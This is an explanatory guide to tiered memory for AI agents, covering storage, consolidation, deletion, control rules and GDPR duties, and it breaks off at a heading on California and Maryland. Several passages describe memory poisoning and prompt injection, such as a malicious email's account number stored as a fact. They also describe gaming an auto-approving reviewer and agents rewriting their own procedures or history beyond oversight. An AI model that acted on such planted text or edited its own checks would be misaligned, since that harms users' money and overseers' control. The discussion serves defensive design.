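# Designing tiered memory for AI agents: retention and control rules

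## What an agent stores and why it is divided into tiers

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (an AI system that reads and produces text) to carry out tasks over several steps, such as searching the web, answering email or ordering food. The model itself begins every session from nothing, so the software around it saves notes and shows them to the model later. OpenAI's ChatGPT began doing this in April 2024 with a list of "saved memories", according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. It can now also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to the help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

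An agent may store a lunch order, a diagnosis and a bank account number that arrived in a stranger's email. Because these items differ so much, many designers divide the memory store into tiers, each with its own rules for how long items last and who or what may write, read, change, delete or act on them.

### Weights, context window and store

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) distinguish three kinds of memory: what a model learned in training, what is available to it during the current exchange, and what the application keeps for later. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls these parametric memory, working memory and explicit external memory.

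The model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, hold what it learned in training. They don't change when a user tells the assistant about an allergy. The context window is the text the model can read at one moment: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any document under discussion, and any saved notes the software has added. The memory store is outside the model, usually in ordinary files or databases.

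The tiers divide the agent's store, where a developer can find, date, edit or remove a line. Nobody can reliably do that with a fact spread across the model's weights. Loomba and Leong point out that, for the same reason, the store can be subject to the same legal duties as any database of personal information. Stored text can still enter the weights through training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a particular setting is on, and deleting a note afterwards does not undo the training.

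The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents still need a separate store even though context windows have grown very large, because a longer window offers no storage across sessions, no selective search through months of history, and no means of deletion or access control. Some experimental evidence supports this. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems in *HEAMS*, a test suite for agent memory. One of the systems puts as much recent history as will fit into the window. It answered about 30% of questions about the longest conversations correctly, against 44–60% for the systems that search a store.

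### The life of one remark

Suppose a user asks an agent for lunch ideas and adds, "I'm allergic to peanuts."

The system first has to select the remark for storage. In one common arrangement, the model decides whether to call a tool that saves information. In another, the software stores every exchange after each turn, regardless of its value. ChatGPT's early saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember, so ChatGPT could easily have missed a passing mention of peanuts.

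The software then writes an entry. Some systems keep the user's sentence verbatim, while others have a language model shorten it to "User has a peanut allergy". The short version is convenient, but it can omit how severe the allergy is, or that it's the user's daughter who has it. A well-designed system also saves the item's provenance, meaning who said it, in which conversation, and on what day.

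Next comes consolidation, in which the system merges and rewrites stored items into shorter or newer ones, often in the background. Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, which offers memory as a managed product, uses a language model to merge duplicates and resolve conflicts, for instance when a user reports a new allergy. Consolidation might combine the peanut entry with a note that the user skipped the satay at a team dinner, producing "Avoids peanuts and most Thai food", which the user never said. Loomba and Leong imagine a worse case, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake and the system infers that the user is no longer allergic.

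Lineage is the chain that links a derived item to the items it came from. Without it, a correction to the peanut entry leaves the line about Thai food unchanged. *PACMI* (2026), a paper on invalidating memories in sequence, uses test cases in which one memory supports a second and the second supports a third, so one piece of new information can undermine all three.

Two months later the user asks the agent to order food for a meeting, without mentioning allergies. The software still has to retrieve the entry. It usually searches by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and fetches the stored items nearest to the request. An allergy is too important to depend on this search. Microsoft (2025) gives allergies as an example of "core memories", which its service retrieves at the start of a conversation.

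The software now pastes the entry into the context window. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how many consumer assistants skip the search and put a whole list of memories into the opening instructions of each conversation. In both cases, the model processes the entry along with the other text in the context window.

The agent may then leave out the satay without giving a reason, or it may tell the caterer that a named guest has a peanut allergy. The second action discloses a health detail to another company. The user may want that, but the agent can't tell from the stored line.

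Deletion, the last stage, may not remove all of the stored information. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the chat in place. A user who wants the allergy gone has to remove both, along with any file or connected app that mentions it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Goel and colleagues tried 100 deletion requests on each of five systems. Their own prototype, MilaMem, carried out 47, a system called Letta carried out 19, and the other three carried out none, mostly because, as connected for the test, they could not act on a request to forget phrased in everyday language. When MilaMem deletes an entry, it hides the entry from search but keeps the original in a raw log.

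### What goes wrong in a single store

Amazon Web Services' *Design an information classification model to identify short-term and long-term memories* lists a single undifferentiated store as an anti-pattern and advises developers to classify each item when they store it. The reasons for dividing the store concern staleness, privacy and manipulation, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

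A stored fact can become outdated without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user hasn't said they stopped cycling, but an agent planning next week's commute should not suggest the bike. The best model tested handled 55.2% of such cases correctly. When Goel and colleagues ran the same scenarios under their own protocol, their five memory systems scored between 36% and 70%.

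The simplest design, which keeps everything in order and shows the model as much as fits, scored highest there. Sorting memories therefore doesn't fix staleness by itself, and a system that extracts facts may discard the sequence of events that would have revealed the change. The simplest design used about 238,000 tokens (word fragments) of model text per question, while the others used under 7,000.

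Storing too much material causes a related failure. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer's old instruction to "always target Java 11" that is still stored but no longer appears in search results because a week of verbose tool logs crowds it out. The most straightforward argument for tiers is that separate indexes for instructions and logs would fix this.

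Private details also surface in the wrong setting. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a question and a list of memories, some of which were irrelevant to the question. In the median model, memories from one area of life intruded on another in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that provoke this failure, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Goel and colleagues had agents write messages to outsiders. With no rules on what the memory store could release, the agents leaked at least one detail that did not belong in the message in 58% to 72% of tasks.

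Even grouping memories by topic helps a little. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the same memories under headings such as health and finance instead of in one flat list. The model could still see every memory, but leakage between domains fell by 8.8 percentage points on average in their best variant.

Headings do not protect secrets that no single note contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. The user later comes across a public directory showing that the code denotes a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each note is harmless when the software writes it, but together they reveal that the user is in counselling, where, and when.

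The remaining problem is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user or the operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, and that the attack may never be fully preventable.

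Memory poisoning is an attack in which such text is saved to a store and so outlasts the session in which it arrived. Ordinary consolidation makes this attack easier because it can drop the record of who made a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who says they live in Seattle with a third party's report that the user lives there. Both can be stored as "The user lives in Seattle", though only the user's own statement should be enough to change an account profile. The paper tested seven ways of writing memories, each with seven models. At least some claims gained authority in this way in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one saved none of the claims in question.

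### Retention rules and control rules

A retention rule sets how long an item stays in memory and what causes its removal. For example, sample code in Microsoft (2026) gives new entries in a memory store a default lifetime of 30 days. That is sensible for a summary of last week's chat but dangerous for a record of a peanut allergy, which is a good reason to set lifetimes for each tier rather than for the whole store.

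A control rule determines who or what may write, read, change, delete or act on an item. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, an agent may keep an unendorsed claim, such as the third party's report about Seattle, as background, but may not take a protected action based on it until the user approves.

A recall rule is a control rule that decides whether the software may show a stored item to the model for a given request. An item it withholds stays in the store, though people easily mistake withholding for deletion. Goel and colleagues added a recall rule to MilaMem that had a second model pass on sensitive details only when the task clearly needed them. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 58% to 32%, and the share of helpful answers fell from 75% to 70%.

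### Five ways to divide the store

Designers draw the lines between tiers in five main ways.

- Type separates records of events (episodic memory), general facts (semantic memory) and rules or skills (procedural memory), terms that the field shares with cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind.
- Permanence separates what should vanish with the session from what should last for weeks or years.
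- Sensitivity separates a diagnosis or a salary from a taste in music.
- Source separates the user's own words from the operator's instructions, the agent's inferences and outside content, meaning text such as emails and web pages that came from neither user nor operator.
- Scope confines an item to one user, team or project, as ChatGPT's project-only memory does by keeping a project's chats and all other chats from drawing on each other.

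A single memory can fall into several categories at once. A user's peanut allergy, for example, is a general fact that is long-lasting, sensitive, stated by the user and relevant in every project. If a store sorted memories only by type, it would put the allergy with the user's preferred date format. Sorting only by sensitivity might prevent the agent ordering lunch from seeing it.

### Four tests of a design

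Four questions make it possible to compare such choices.

Oversight depends on whether responsible people can see what shaped an action. If the caterer's order came without satay, an operator or auditor should be able to trace the omission to the remark about peanuts. Jayaram and colleagues want every recalled memory to be traceable to the user, agent, model or policy that produced it. Current products fall short of that. ChatGPT, for example, can list sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

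Users control an agent's memory if they can see, correct and remove the items in it. Asking the agent what it remembers is not enough. When Goel and colleagues tried this, the best system scored 84% for complete and accurate reports, and no system carried out more than 4% of requested corrections. Labels can also mislead users. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a fact but does not delete the source.

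Privacy depends on whether the system keeps or reveals more than its purpose needs. Goel and colleagues measure privacy by whether what the system discloses from memory suits the setting. Data-protection law also limits what the system may store and for how long.

A memory design resists manipulation if a stranger's text cannot steer the agent's later actions. Such text need not be false or look like an attack, as in the Seattle example, so a design can fail even when a filter that checks for suspicious wording finds none.

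An empty store would do well on privacy and resistance to manipulation but would be useless, so usefulness has to be considered throughout. The tests also conflict with each other. For example, MilaMem's raw log would help an auditor reconstruct what the agent knew on the day of the lunch order because it keeps the record of the allergy that the user asked the agent to forget.

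## Sorting memory by kind and deciding who may write each kind

The split by type came to AI agents from psychology. In 1972 Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory of events, such as a dinner at which a friend's throat began to swell, from semantic memory of facts, such as that satay contains peanuts. Larry Squire later elaborated a broader division that groups both under declarative memory and classes procedural memory as nondeclarative. Munirathinam (2026), who proposes a common format for agent memory called *memorywire*, credits these two psychologists with the categories that most agent frameworks now use.

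The question of who may write each kind of memory arose only once engineers built the categories into software, so neither psychologist had any reason to ask it.

### The stores in Soar and ACT-R

Soar, a cognitive architecture begun in the early 1980s, has a working memory for the agent's current situation and goals, and three long-term memories: procedural, semantic and episodic. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) shows how they are used together when an agent is asked when it last saw its aunt. The agent uses rules in procedural memory to interpret the question, look up its mother's sister in semantic memory, search episodic memory for their latest meeting, and answer.

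Soar automatically saves an episode, a snapshot of working memory, at the end of every decision. It does not store facts automatically. A developer can load them from an existing knowledge base, and the agent can deliberately store one at any time.

Soar creates new rules through a process called chunking. When an agent has no rule for a situation, it reasons through the problem step by step. Soar then identifies the features the answer depended on and compiles them into a rule. The next time those features appear, the rule supplies the answer without the reasoning. Soar does not chunk decisions that relied on numerical estimates of reward, because the same reasoning might produce a different answer another time.

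ACT-R, whose developers mainly want to model human behaviour, has one declarative store and one store of rules. Whenever ACT-R clears one of the small buffers that make up its working memory, it adds an item to the declarative store, as Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. It forms a new rule by merging two that fired in succession. The merged rule starts with a low score. ACT-R must learn it again several times before preferring it to the original pair, whereas Soar uses a new rule straight away.

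Designers of language agents could adopt ACT-R's probation period. A procedure that an agent derived from one unusual experience would then have no effect until the agent learned the same lesson again. This would not stop an attacker who could repeat the lesson.

Soar and ACT-R differ on whether events need a separate store, which Laird considers the least fundamental difference between them. A third architecture, Companion, has a single long-term memory organised into bundles of related statements called microtheories, according to *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024). But Soar and ACT-R both keep rules apart from facts and events, because a rule can act as soon as its conditions match the contents of working memory, while a stored fact normally does nothing until one rule calls for it and another uses it.

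Both architectures also stop the agent from editing certain records about its memories, such as how recently and how often it has used each one. The architecture maintains these records itself, and the agent can influence them only indirectly, for example by rehearsing a fact. Laird is open to letting agents read the records but considers letting them make changes more problematic, because changes would interfere with the processes that maintain the records. A language agent's surrounding software could do the equivalent by recording who wrote an item and when, in a field that the model can't edit.

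### Why procedural memory is riskier to write

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the scheme to agents built on language models. Its framework, CoALA, is now the standard reference for agent memory, according to *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026), which is otherwise critical of it.

CoALA keeps the episodic and semantic stores. Generative Agents, a set of simulated characters in a sandbox game, use both. Each character keeps a list of events in episodic memory. From time to time, a language model draws a general statement from these events, such as "I like to ski now", and the statement is added to semantic memory.

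Procedural memory is stored in the model's weights and the agent's code. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, can add to its own code. It writes a small program for a task, runs it, and saves it to a skill library only after judging from the game's feedback that the task is complete. Saved skills can call one another, so the program for fighting a zombie may call the one for making a stone sword.

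Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory "significantly riskier" than writing to the other stores, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent "subvert its designers' intentions". In their framework, the episodic and semantic stores can start empty, but a designer has to supply the first procedures or the agent won't run. This may explain the added risk, since an agent that rewrites those procedures is changing something its designer chose and presumably tested. A mistaken fact does harm when the agent retrieves and relies on it, whereas a mistaken procedure can run every time its conditions recur and, in a library like Voyager's, can also break every skill that calls it.

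The most serious case is an agent that changes the procedures by which it learns or makes decisions, since these include any checks on its later changes. Sumers and colleagues describe such updates as risky for both functionality and alignment, meaning whether the agent still does what its designers intend. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that made such updates. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether bad procedures do more harm than bad facts.

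They also use an imaginary shopping assistant to show how to turn the argument into permissions. The assistant may read and write episodic memory, so it can record new conversations with customers. It should not update semantic memory, which holds the items for sale, or procedural memory, which holds its code, so it may only read them.

Semantic memory is restricted mainly because the catalogue belongs to the shop, not because facts are risky to store. The assistant should still be able to record a customer's peanut allergy, which is as much a fact as a price. A permission for semantic memory therefore has to distinguish facts about the user from facts that the operator maintains for everyone.

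Procedural memory is also hard to find. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) notes that it is either buried in the weights or scattered across prompt templates, skill libraries and workflow scripts. Controlling who can write to the skill library therefore doesn't protect the prompt templates. Skills deserve particular care. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), an agent that recognises a familiar problem can retrieve the matching skill and run it directly, bypassing slower reasoning. This saves time but gives the model one less chance to notice that the skill is wrong.

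### From the argument to control rules

The table below extends the shopping example to a general-purpose assistant. It is one reasonable reading of the argument, and an operator with a low-risk product could loosen its rules.

| Kind of item | Who writes it | What the agent may do | When a person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | The software, automatically | Read, but not edit | Never for routine additions |
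| Facts about the user | The agent, from what the user says | Add and replace | Before a costly or irreversible action relies on one |
| Shared facts, such as prices and policies | The operator | Read and propose corrections | Before any correction takes effect |
| Skills and standing instructions | The user or the operator | Read and propose changes | Before first use and after every change |
| Permissions and the rules of the memory itself | The operator | At most read | The operator makes every change |

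Preventing the agent from changing or deleting recorded events helps oversight, because an agent that could revise its history could remove the evidence of a mistake. Users still need a way to delete events, so the restriction applies only to the agent.

Approval has to cover deletions as well as additions. Sumers and colleagues single out deleting and modifying procedures as actions that could harm an agent from within. For example, deleting the instruction "ask before paying anyone new" is as dangerous as adding one to pay without asking.

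The drawback of these rules is that they restrict self-written procedures, which are useful. Voyager explored more of its world and got further in the game with its skill library than without it. Having a person approve every skill would slow that learning, and a person with forty requests waiting would probably stop reading them.

Some developers therefore let the model write procedures unsupervised. In an engineering post about a memory system for a smart-home assistant, the search-software company Elastic describes three indexes, one for each of CoALA's long-term kinds of memory. The software writes an event for every user message before the model replies. A language model then reads recent events and proposes new facts and new playbooks, which are step-by-step guides to problems such as a sensor that keeps disconnecting. When a user writes "thanks, that worked", the model adds one to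 the playbook's success count. When the user disagrees, the model can rewrite the steps.

No person approves a playbook in this design. A user's thanks is weak evidence that a procedure is safe, since people will also thank an assistant that fixed their connection by switching off the firewall. Elastic's 168-question test checked whether the system found the right memories and kept users' data apart, but it did not assess the quality of the playbooks.

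A system can check new procedures without requiring a person to approve each one. An agent can try a procedure in a sandbox first. Voyager in effect does this, because its mistakes stay inside a game. The software can also hold a procedure back until the agent has arrived at it several times, as ACT-R does with new rules. Human reviewers can then focus on procedures that spend money, send messages, change permissions or delete things.

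### Instruction files and locked blocks

Much of the procedural memory in current agents is stored in ordinary text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has two kinds, which the company's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes mainly by author. People write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md. The agent writes its own notes in a folder that Anthropic calls auto memory, where it records build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has picked up. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files that apply and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to its own notes, whichever limit comes first.

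CLAUDE.md files form their own hierarchy. An organisation's IT department can install one that applies to everyone using a machine and that users can't switch off. A user can have a personal file for all projects, a team can share one for a single project, and a programmer can keep a separate file of private notes about that project.

The shared project file is stored with the code, so anyone with permission to change the code can usually change the agent's instructions too. Sumers and colleagues would treat a source that outsiders can edit, such as live Wikipedia, as part of an agent's environment, and would count only a copy under the agent's control as its memory. By that standard, a shared CLAUDE.md file is closer to environment than to memory, even though the agent reads it as instructions. Its control rule is whatever review the team requires before accepting a code change.

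Dividing memory by author also differs from dividing it by type. If a user tells Claude Code to "always use pnpm, not npm" (two tools for installing software packages), the agent saves the remark in auto memory. It goes into CLAUDE.md only if the user asks for that or edits the file directly. A standing instruction, which is procedural, is therefore stored in the tier that the agent writes freely. This does little harm when the instruction concerns package tools, because the user did say it and can open the folder and delete it. But designers can't assume that all of the agent's procedures are in the human-written files.

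OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, stores its persona and operating instructions, in files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, in the same workspace as its memories. All of these files are plain text. Their names distinguish the kinds of memory but don't restrict who can write to them, so the agent can edit any of them with its ordinary file tools unless the owner restricts access.

Letta, the successor to MemGPT, comes closer to enforcing limits on what the agent can write. It keeps some blocks of text in the model's context window at all times and gives the agent tools for editing them. A developer can mark a block as read-only, which prevents the agent from changing it with those tools. A company might make the block containing its refund policy read-only and let the agent edit the block about the customer.

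A lock of this kind protects the wording of an instruction but doesn't make the model obey it. Anthropic says that CLAUDE.md reaches the model as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance. If two files conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic directs users to hooks (commands that run automatically at fixed points) and to permission settings that the software enforces. An instruction never to publish code without review therefore needs both a write permission that stops the agent from deleting it and a check outside the model that blocks unreviewed code from being published.

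### Fixing the type when an item is written

These products all handle memory types differently, so an agent that moves from one to another may lose the distinctions. *memorywire* proposes a common format. Every request to store an item must state its type (semantic, episodic, procedural or emotional), and any database that adopts the format must return the same type when it retrieves the item. Because the request states the type, the software can apply a different control rule to each type before storing the item.

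A request can also carry a flag that requires approval, and an operator can set policies that send unflagged requests to a reviewer. The reviewer sees how the proposed item differs from what is already in the store and can accept it, reject it or merge it with an existing entry. Until the reviewer decides, the item stays out of every search, so the agent can't act on it. The same procedure covers deletions and merges.

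Procedural items get an extra check. *memorywire* represents a procedure as a state machine, a list of stages and the conditions for moving between them. For booking a flight, the stages might be searching, confirming and paying. The library that runs these machines also accepts fields naming functions to run before or after a step, which an attacker could use to run arbitrary code. Munirathinam's software accepts only five harmless fields and rejects the rest. Because items are sorted by type, the software can check each procedure against a fixed format without having to judge anyone's intentions. The check would still miss an attack if a later version of the library added a way to run code through a permitted field.

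The approval step is less well established and is off by default. The reviewing tool has an optional feature that detects which kinds of request a reviewer always accepts and starts accepting them automatically. This saves effort, but it would let someone establish a harmless pattern first and exploit it later. A study of whether reviewers work faster with the tool than by approving everything blindly is planned but not yet done, so nobody yet knows how well people catch bad memories this way.

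Another problem is that the program making the request chooses the type, and that program is often the agent. Suppose an operator requires approval only for procedural items. An agent that has read a malicious email could store the email's instruction as a semantic item, which needs no approval. Munirathinam acknowledges that the format provides no way to distinguish a real fact from a planted one, and that if an agent is deceived, its false memory will be stored and recalled faithfully.

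### What type does not reveal

A memory's type is a poor guide to its sensitivity. Suppose a user mentions a new diagnosis of epilepsy. The agent could store an event ("On 3 March the user said a neurologist had diagnosed epilepsy"), a fact ("The user has epilepsy") or an instruction ("Never suggest that the user drive to a meeting"). Even the instruction hints at the condition without naming it. A designer who gave extra protection to only one type would leave information about the diagnosis exposed in the other two.

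*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) avoids this mistake in its memory design, MaRS. Each item has a type (episodic, semantic, social or task-related) and separate fields for sensitivity and provenance, so the software can find sensitive items of every type. The design still depends on something assigning each item the right sensitivity score.

A memory's type is also a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. An approval rule for procedures would stop the instruction "Always pay this supplier through account 4471" but not the fact "The supplier's account number is 4471." An agent paying the next invoice would send the money to the same account in both cases.

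The analogy with Soar does not hold here. In Soar, the account number would sit in semantic memory until a rule retrieved it, and a developer could inspect that rule. A language agent places facts, events and instructions in the same context window as text, and the model may treat any sentence as a reason to act. Sumers and colleagues present text as an advantage because it lets all parts of an agent share one representation. But it also means that write permissions cannot reliably separate instructions, the most dangerous type of memory, from facts and events.

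Consolidation makes the kinds of memory even harder to separate. The background process in *memorywire* promotes recent items to long-term memory by writing them as semantic ones, whatever their original kind. Elastic's process turns events into facts and playbooks. An event such as "an email gave the supplier's account as 4471" can become a plain statement about the supplier, much as the third party's report about Seattle became a plain statement about where the user lives. That statement would then change the agent's next payment, even though nobody had written to the procedural tier.

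A single item can also be both a fact and an instruction. Munirathinam's PurgeBench test plants 30 malicious entries in a store and measures how well different procedures clean it up. In one class of entry, the attacker's instruction is part of an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. No automatic method except wiping the whole store removed any of these entries, because deleting the instruction would also have deleted the true fact beside it. Munirathinam's own software sets suspicious entries aside for a person to examine. The test and the software have the same author, but the difficulty would arise in any store whose items are whole sentences.

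Designers could classify items by effect instead of by grammar. The account number would then count as procedural because changing it redirects a payment. Applied literally, this test would also cover the peanut allergy, which changes a lunch order, and almost everything else worth remembering. The test works only with a threshold, such as requiring approval for any stored value that determines where money goes, who gets access or what the agent tells an outsider. For those values, the designer also needs to know where the item came from, which is recorded in its provenance label, not its type.

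Type-based permissions therefore work best for things that software runs or enforces, such as code, skill scripts, hooks and state machines, and are much weaker for sentences that a model only reads.

### Is human memory a good model for a database?

An agent's memory needs records that can be locked against later revision and parts that an administrator can maintain. Human memory has neither, so a database engineer might wonder why anyone would organise an agent's text records like a human mind.

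The borrowed categories are also imprecise. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) notes that research on how human memories consolidate suggests that the systems interact substantially and that one kind of memory gradually changes into another. Researchers also disagree on how to apply the categories to machines. CoALA counts a model's weights as procedural memory, while *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* counts them as semantic.

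*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* makes the more practical criticism that CoALA distinguishes facts from events but puts both in long-term memory and gives no rules for handling either. A research finding should stay until better evidence replaces it, while a note that the user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it develops into a lasting habit.

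The best reply is that categories can be useful to an engineer without being true of the brain. Munirathinam claims only that the four types in *memorywire* are the ones existing frameworks refer to most often, not that they are correct. Elastic defends its three indexes by pointing to differences in the data that don't depend on any theory of human memory. Events arrive constantly, facts need checking for duplicates and replacing when the user's life changes, and playbooks build up a record of successes and failures.

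This reply justifies a category only if some rule depends on it. Separating procedures from everything else is easy to justify because it determines who may write what. Separating events from facts is justified if the store keeps events as evidence. Elastic's instructions to its consolidating model require every new fact to list the events that support it, which would let an auditor trace "The user has epilepsy" to the conversation in March.

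The emotional type in *memorywire* is harder to justify. Munirathinam argues that emotional associations often trigger or suppress particular tools, but the format has no special check for them as it does for procedures. Its sample emotional memory is that Alice expressed anxiety when discussing flights, and its sample episodic memory is that Alice said she was nervous about her flight. An agent could reasonably file either memory under either type, and both would need the same protection.

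## What data-protection law requires of each tier

Data-protection law applies in almost the same way to facts, events and procedures. A diagnosis of epilepsy is health data whether it is stored as a fact, as part of an event or within a procedure. An organisation's duties depend on why it holds the data, how long that reason lasts, and how sensitive the data is.

The most influential data-protection law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, of which Britain keeps its own version. Its main duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. For a consumer assistant, that is usually the company that runs it. The agent itself can't be the controller. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, stresses in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on AI agents, that organisations stay responsible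 however independently their software acts.

The GDPR exempts people acting for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to plan family meals probably doesn't have duties under it, but a company selling the same agent as a service does.

### Purpose, minimisation, accuracy and storage

Article 5 of the GDPR contains the principles that matter most for a memory store. One of them, purpose limitation, requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. If a user mentions a peanut allergy so that the agent can order lunch, the company can't simply reuse that fact to price the user's travel insurance.

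Data minimisation means data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, adds that a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose in another way. A caterer needs to know that one meal must be peanut-free, but perhaps not whose meal it is. However, "adequate" can require a longer note. If the agent's summary doesn't say that the user's daughter is the one with the allergy, it is too short for its purpose.

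The accuracy principle requires a controller to keep data up to date where necessary and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. The ICO reports a concern that one wrong item in an agent's memory, whether acquired or invented by the agent, could affect many later decisions.

The type of memory has some effect on how inaccurate data should be corrected. If a neurologist withdraws a user's epilepsy diagnosis, the stored fact "The user has epilepsy" becomes wrong. The event record "On 3 March the user said a neurologist had diagnosed epilepsy" is still true, but an agent that retrieves only that record will draw the wrong conclusion. British law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", so a designer should attach the correction to the event as well as replacing the fact.

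Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a number of days, so a designer has to work out the period from the purpose and be able to defend it.

Article 25 requires controllers to build these principles into a system from the start. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each purpose. This limits how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores the data, and who can access it. The limits on storage time and access serve as retention and control rules for every tier. A memory feature that saves everything indefinitely unless the user changes a setting is hard to reconcile with Article 25.

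### Is "it may be useful some day" a purpose?

When a user mentions cycling to work, nobody knows whether the remark will matter later, so a developer might describe the purpose of the whole memory store as "to help with future requests".

If the purpose is to help with future requests, minimisation removes nothing, because any remark might help, and the storage period never ends, because there will always be more requests. Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, likewise notes that a controller can't determine a storage period without a specified purpose. The ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", or draft purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do.

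The best reply is that personalisation is the service. People who turn on an assistant's memory want it to remember things before anyone can tell which ones will be useful. An assistant that had discarded the remark about cycling couldn't take the user's broken leg into account when planning next week's commute. Some of those the ICO consulted argued that wider access to context helps agents learn and perform better. Others suggested that people could gradually give an agent access to more information once it has shown that it works properly.

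This reply has some force, but storing data can be useful to the user without being necessary. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Meta could justify personalising its social network as necessary for its contract with users. The court required such processing to be objectively indispensable to the service, and thought that personalised content, though useful, did not appear to meet that standard. The argument from necessity is stronger for an assistant that people choose for its memory, because it can't remember anything without storing data. Its operator may also be able to rely on consent or legitimate interests, which are separate legal grounds.

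Personalisation therefore justifies some tiers much better than others. It is a good reason to keep a preference that the user asked the agent to save. It is a weaker reason to keep five years of full transcripts, since a short list of preferences might produce nearly the same service. It is a still weaker reason to keep information about friends and colleagues mentioned in the user's messages, because they never asked for the service.

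A designer can test each tier's purpose by writing one line that names the data, the task it serves and the event that ends the need for it. "Food restrictions, for choosing meals, until the user changes or removes them" passes. "Conversation history, for a better experience" fails because no event would end the need.

### Special categories, including guesses

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories are health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. For a consumer assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent.

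Article 9's list doesn't match what people consider sensitive. It covers a mild peanut allergy, as health data, but not a salary, a bank account number or a password, even though a leaked password could do far more harm. A tier built only to satisfy Article 9 would leave out some of the items that most need protection.

An agent can also infer special-category data that nobody gave it. For example, it could combine a booking code with a public directory to work out that a user is in counselling. The ICO expects organisations to assess whether their agents could make and use such inferences. If an agent could, the organisation needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, and must tell people this could happen. Alternatively, the organisation can use technical restrictions to stop the agent from drawing or using the inferences.

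The ICO says explicit consent is difficult to obtain properly unless people have a genuine choice. One example it gives is a service that works without the sensitive data but offers more personalisation to people who choose to share it. A health tier that stays off until the user turns it on would fit that description, unlike a single sign-up box covering all kinds of memory.

### Correction, erasure and restriction

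Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed. Article 17 lets them have data erased in several situations, including when the controller no longer needs the data for its purpose, when the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains, and when the processing was unlawful from the start.

The GDPR doesn't require erasure requests to take a particular form, so a user who types "forget my allergy" to an agent has arguably made one. The controller normally has a month to respond, and it can't treat the request as a casual remark just because the agent has no deletion tool.

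The right to erasure has exceptions. A controller may keep data that it needs to meet an obligation under EU or national law, to establish or defend legal claims, or for certain public-interest purposes such as public health and research. Each exception covers only the data needed for that purpose. For example, a dispute over one catering order justifies keeping the records of that order but not the rest of the user's history.

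Article 18 creates restriction, a middle state in which the controller keeps the data but mostly stops using it. For example, a user can ask for restriction while the controller checks whether a disputed item is accurate. A recall rule could help carry out a restriction, but not an erasure. MilaMem would therefore need an exception to justify keeping deleted entries in its raw log.

Correcting a memory is harder when the agent has derived other memories from it. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent judges a prospective tenant unreliable because of incorrect information. If the agent gathered data from many places and drew further conclusions from it, the company may struggle to find the original error and every conclusion based on it. The law doesn't explicitly require lineage records, but without them a company will have difficulty showing that it has corrected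 the item fully.

People who have never used the agent also have these rights. If a user tells an assistant about a friend's illness, the friend can ask the company what data it holds about them. The company would find that data very hard to locate if its memory store were indexed only by user.

### California and Maryland

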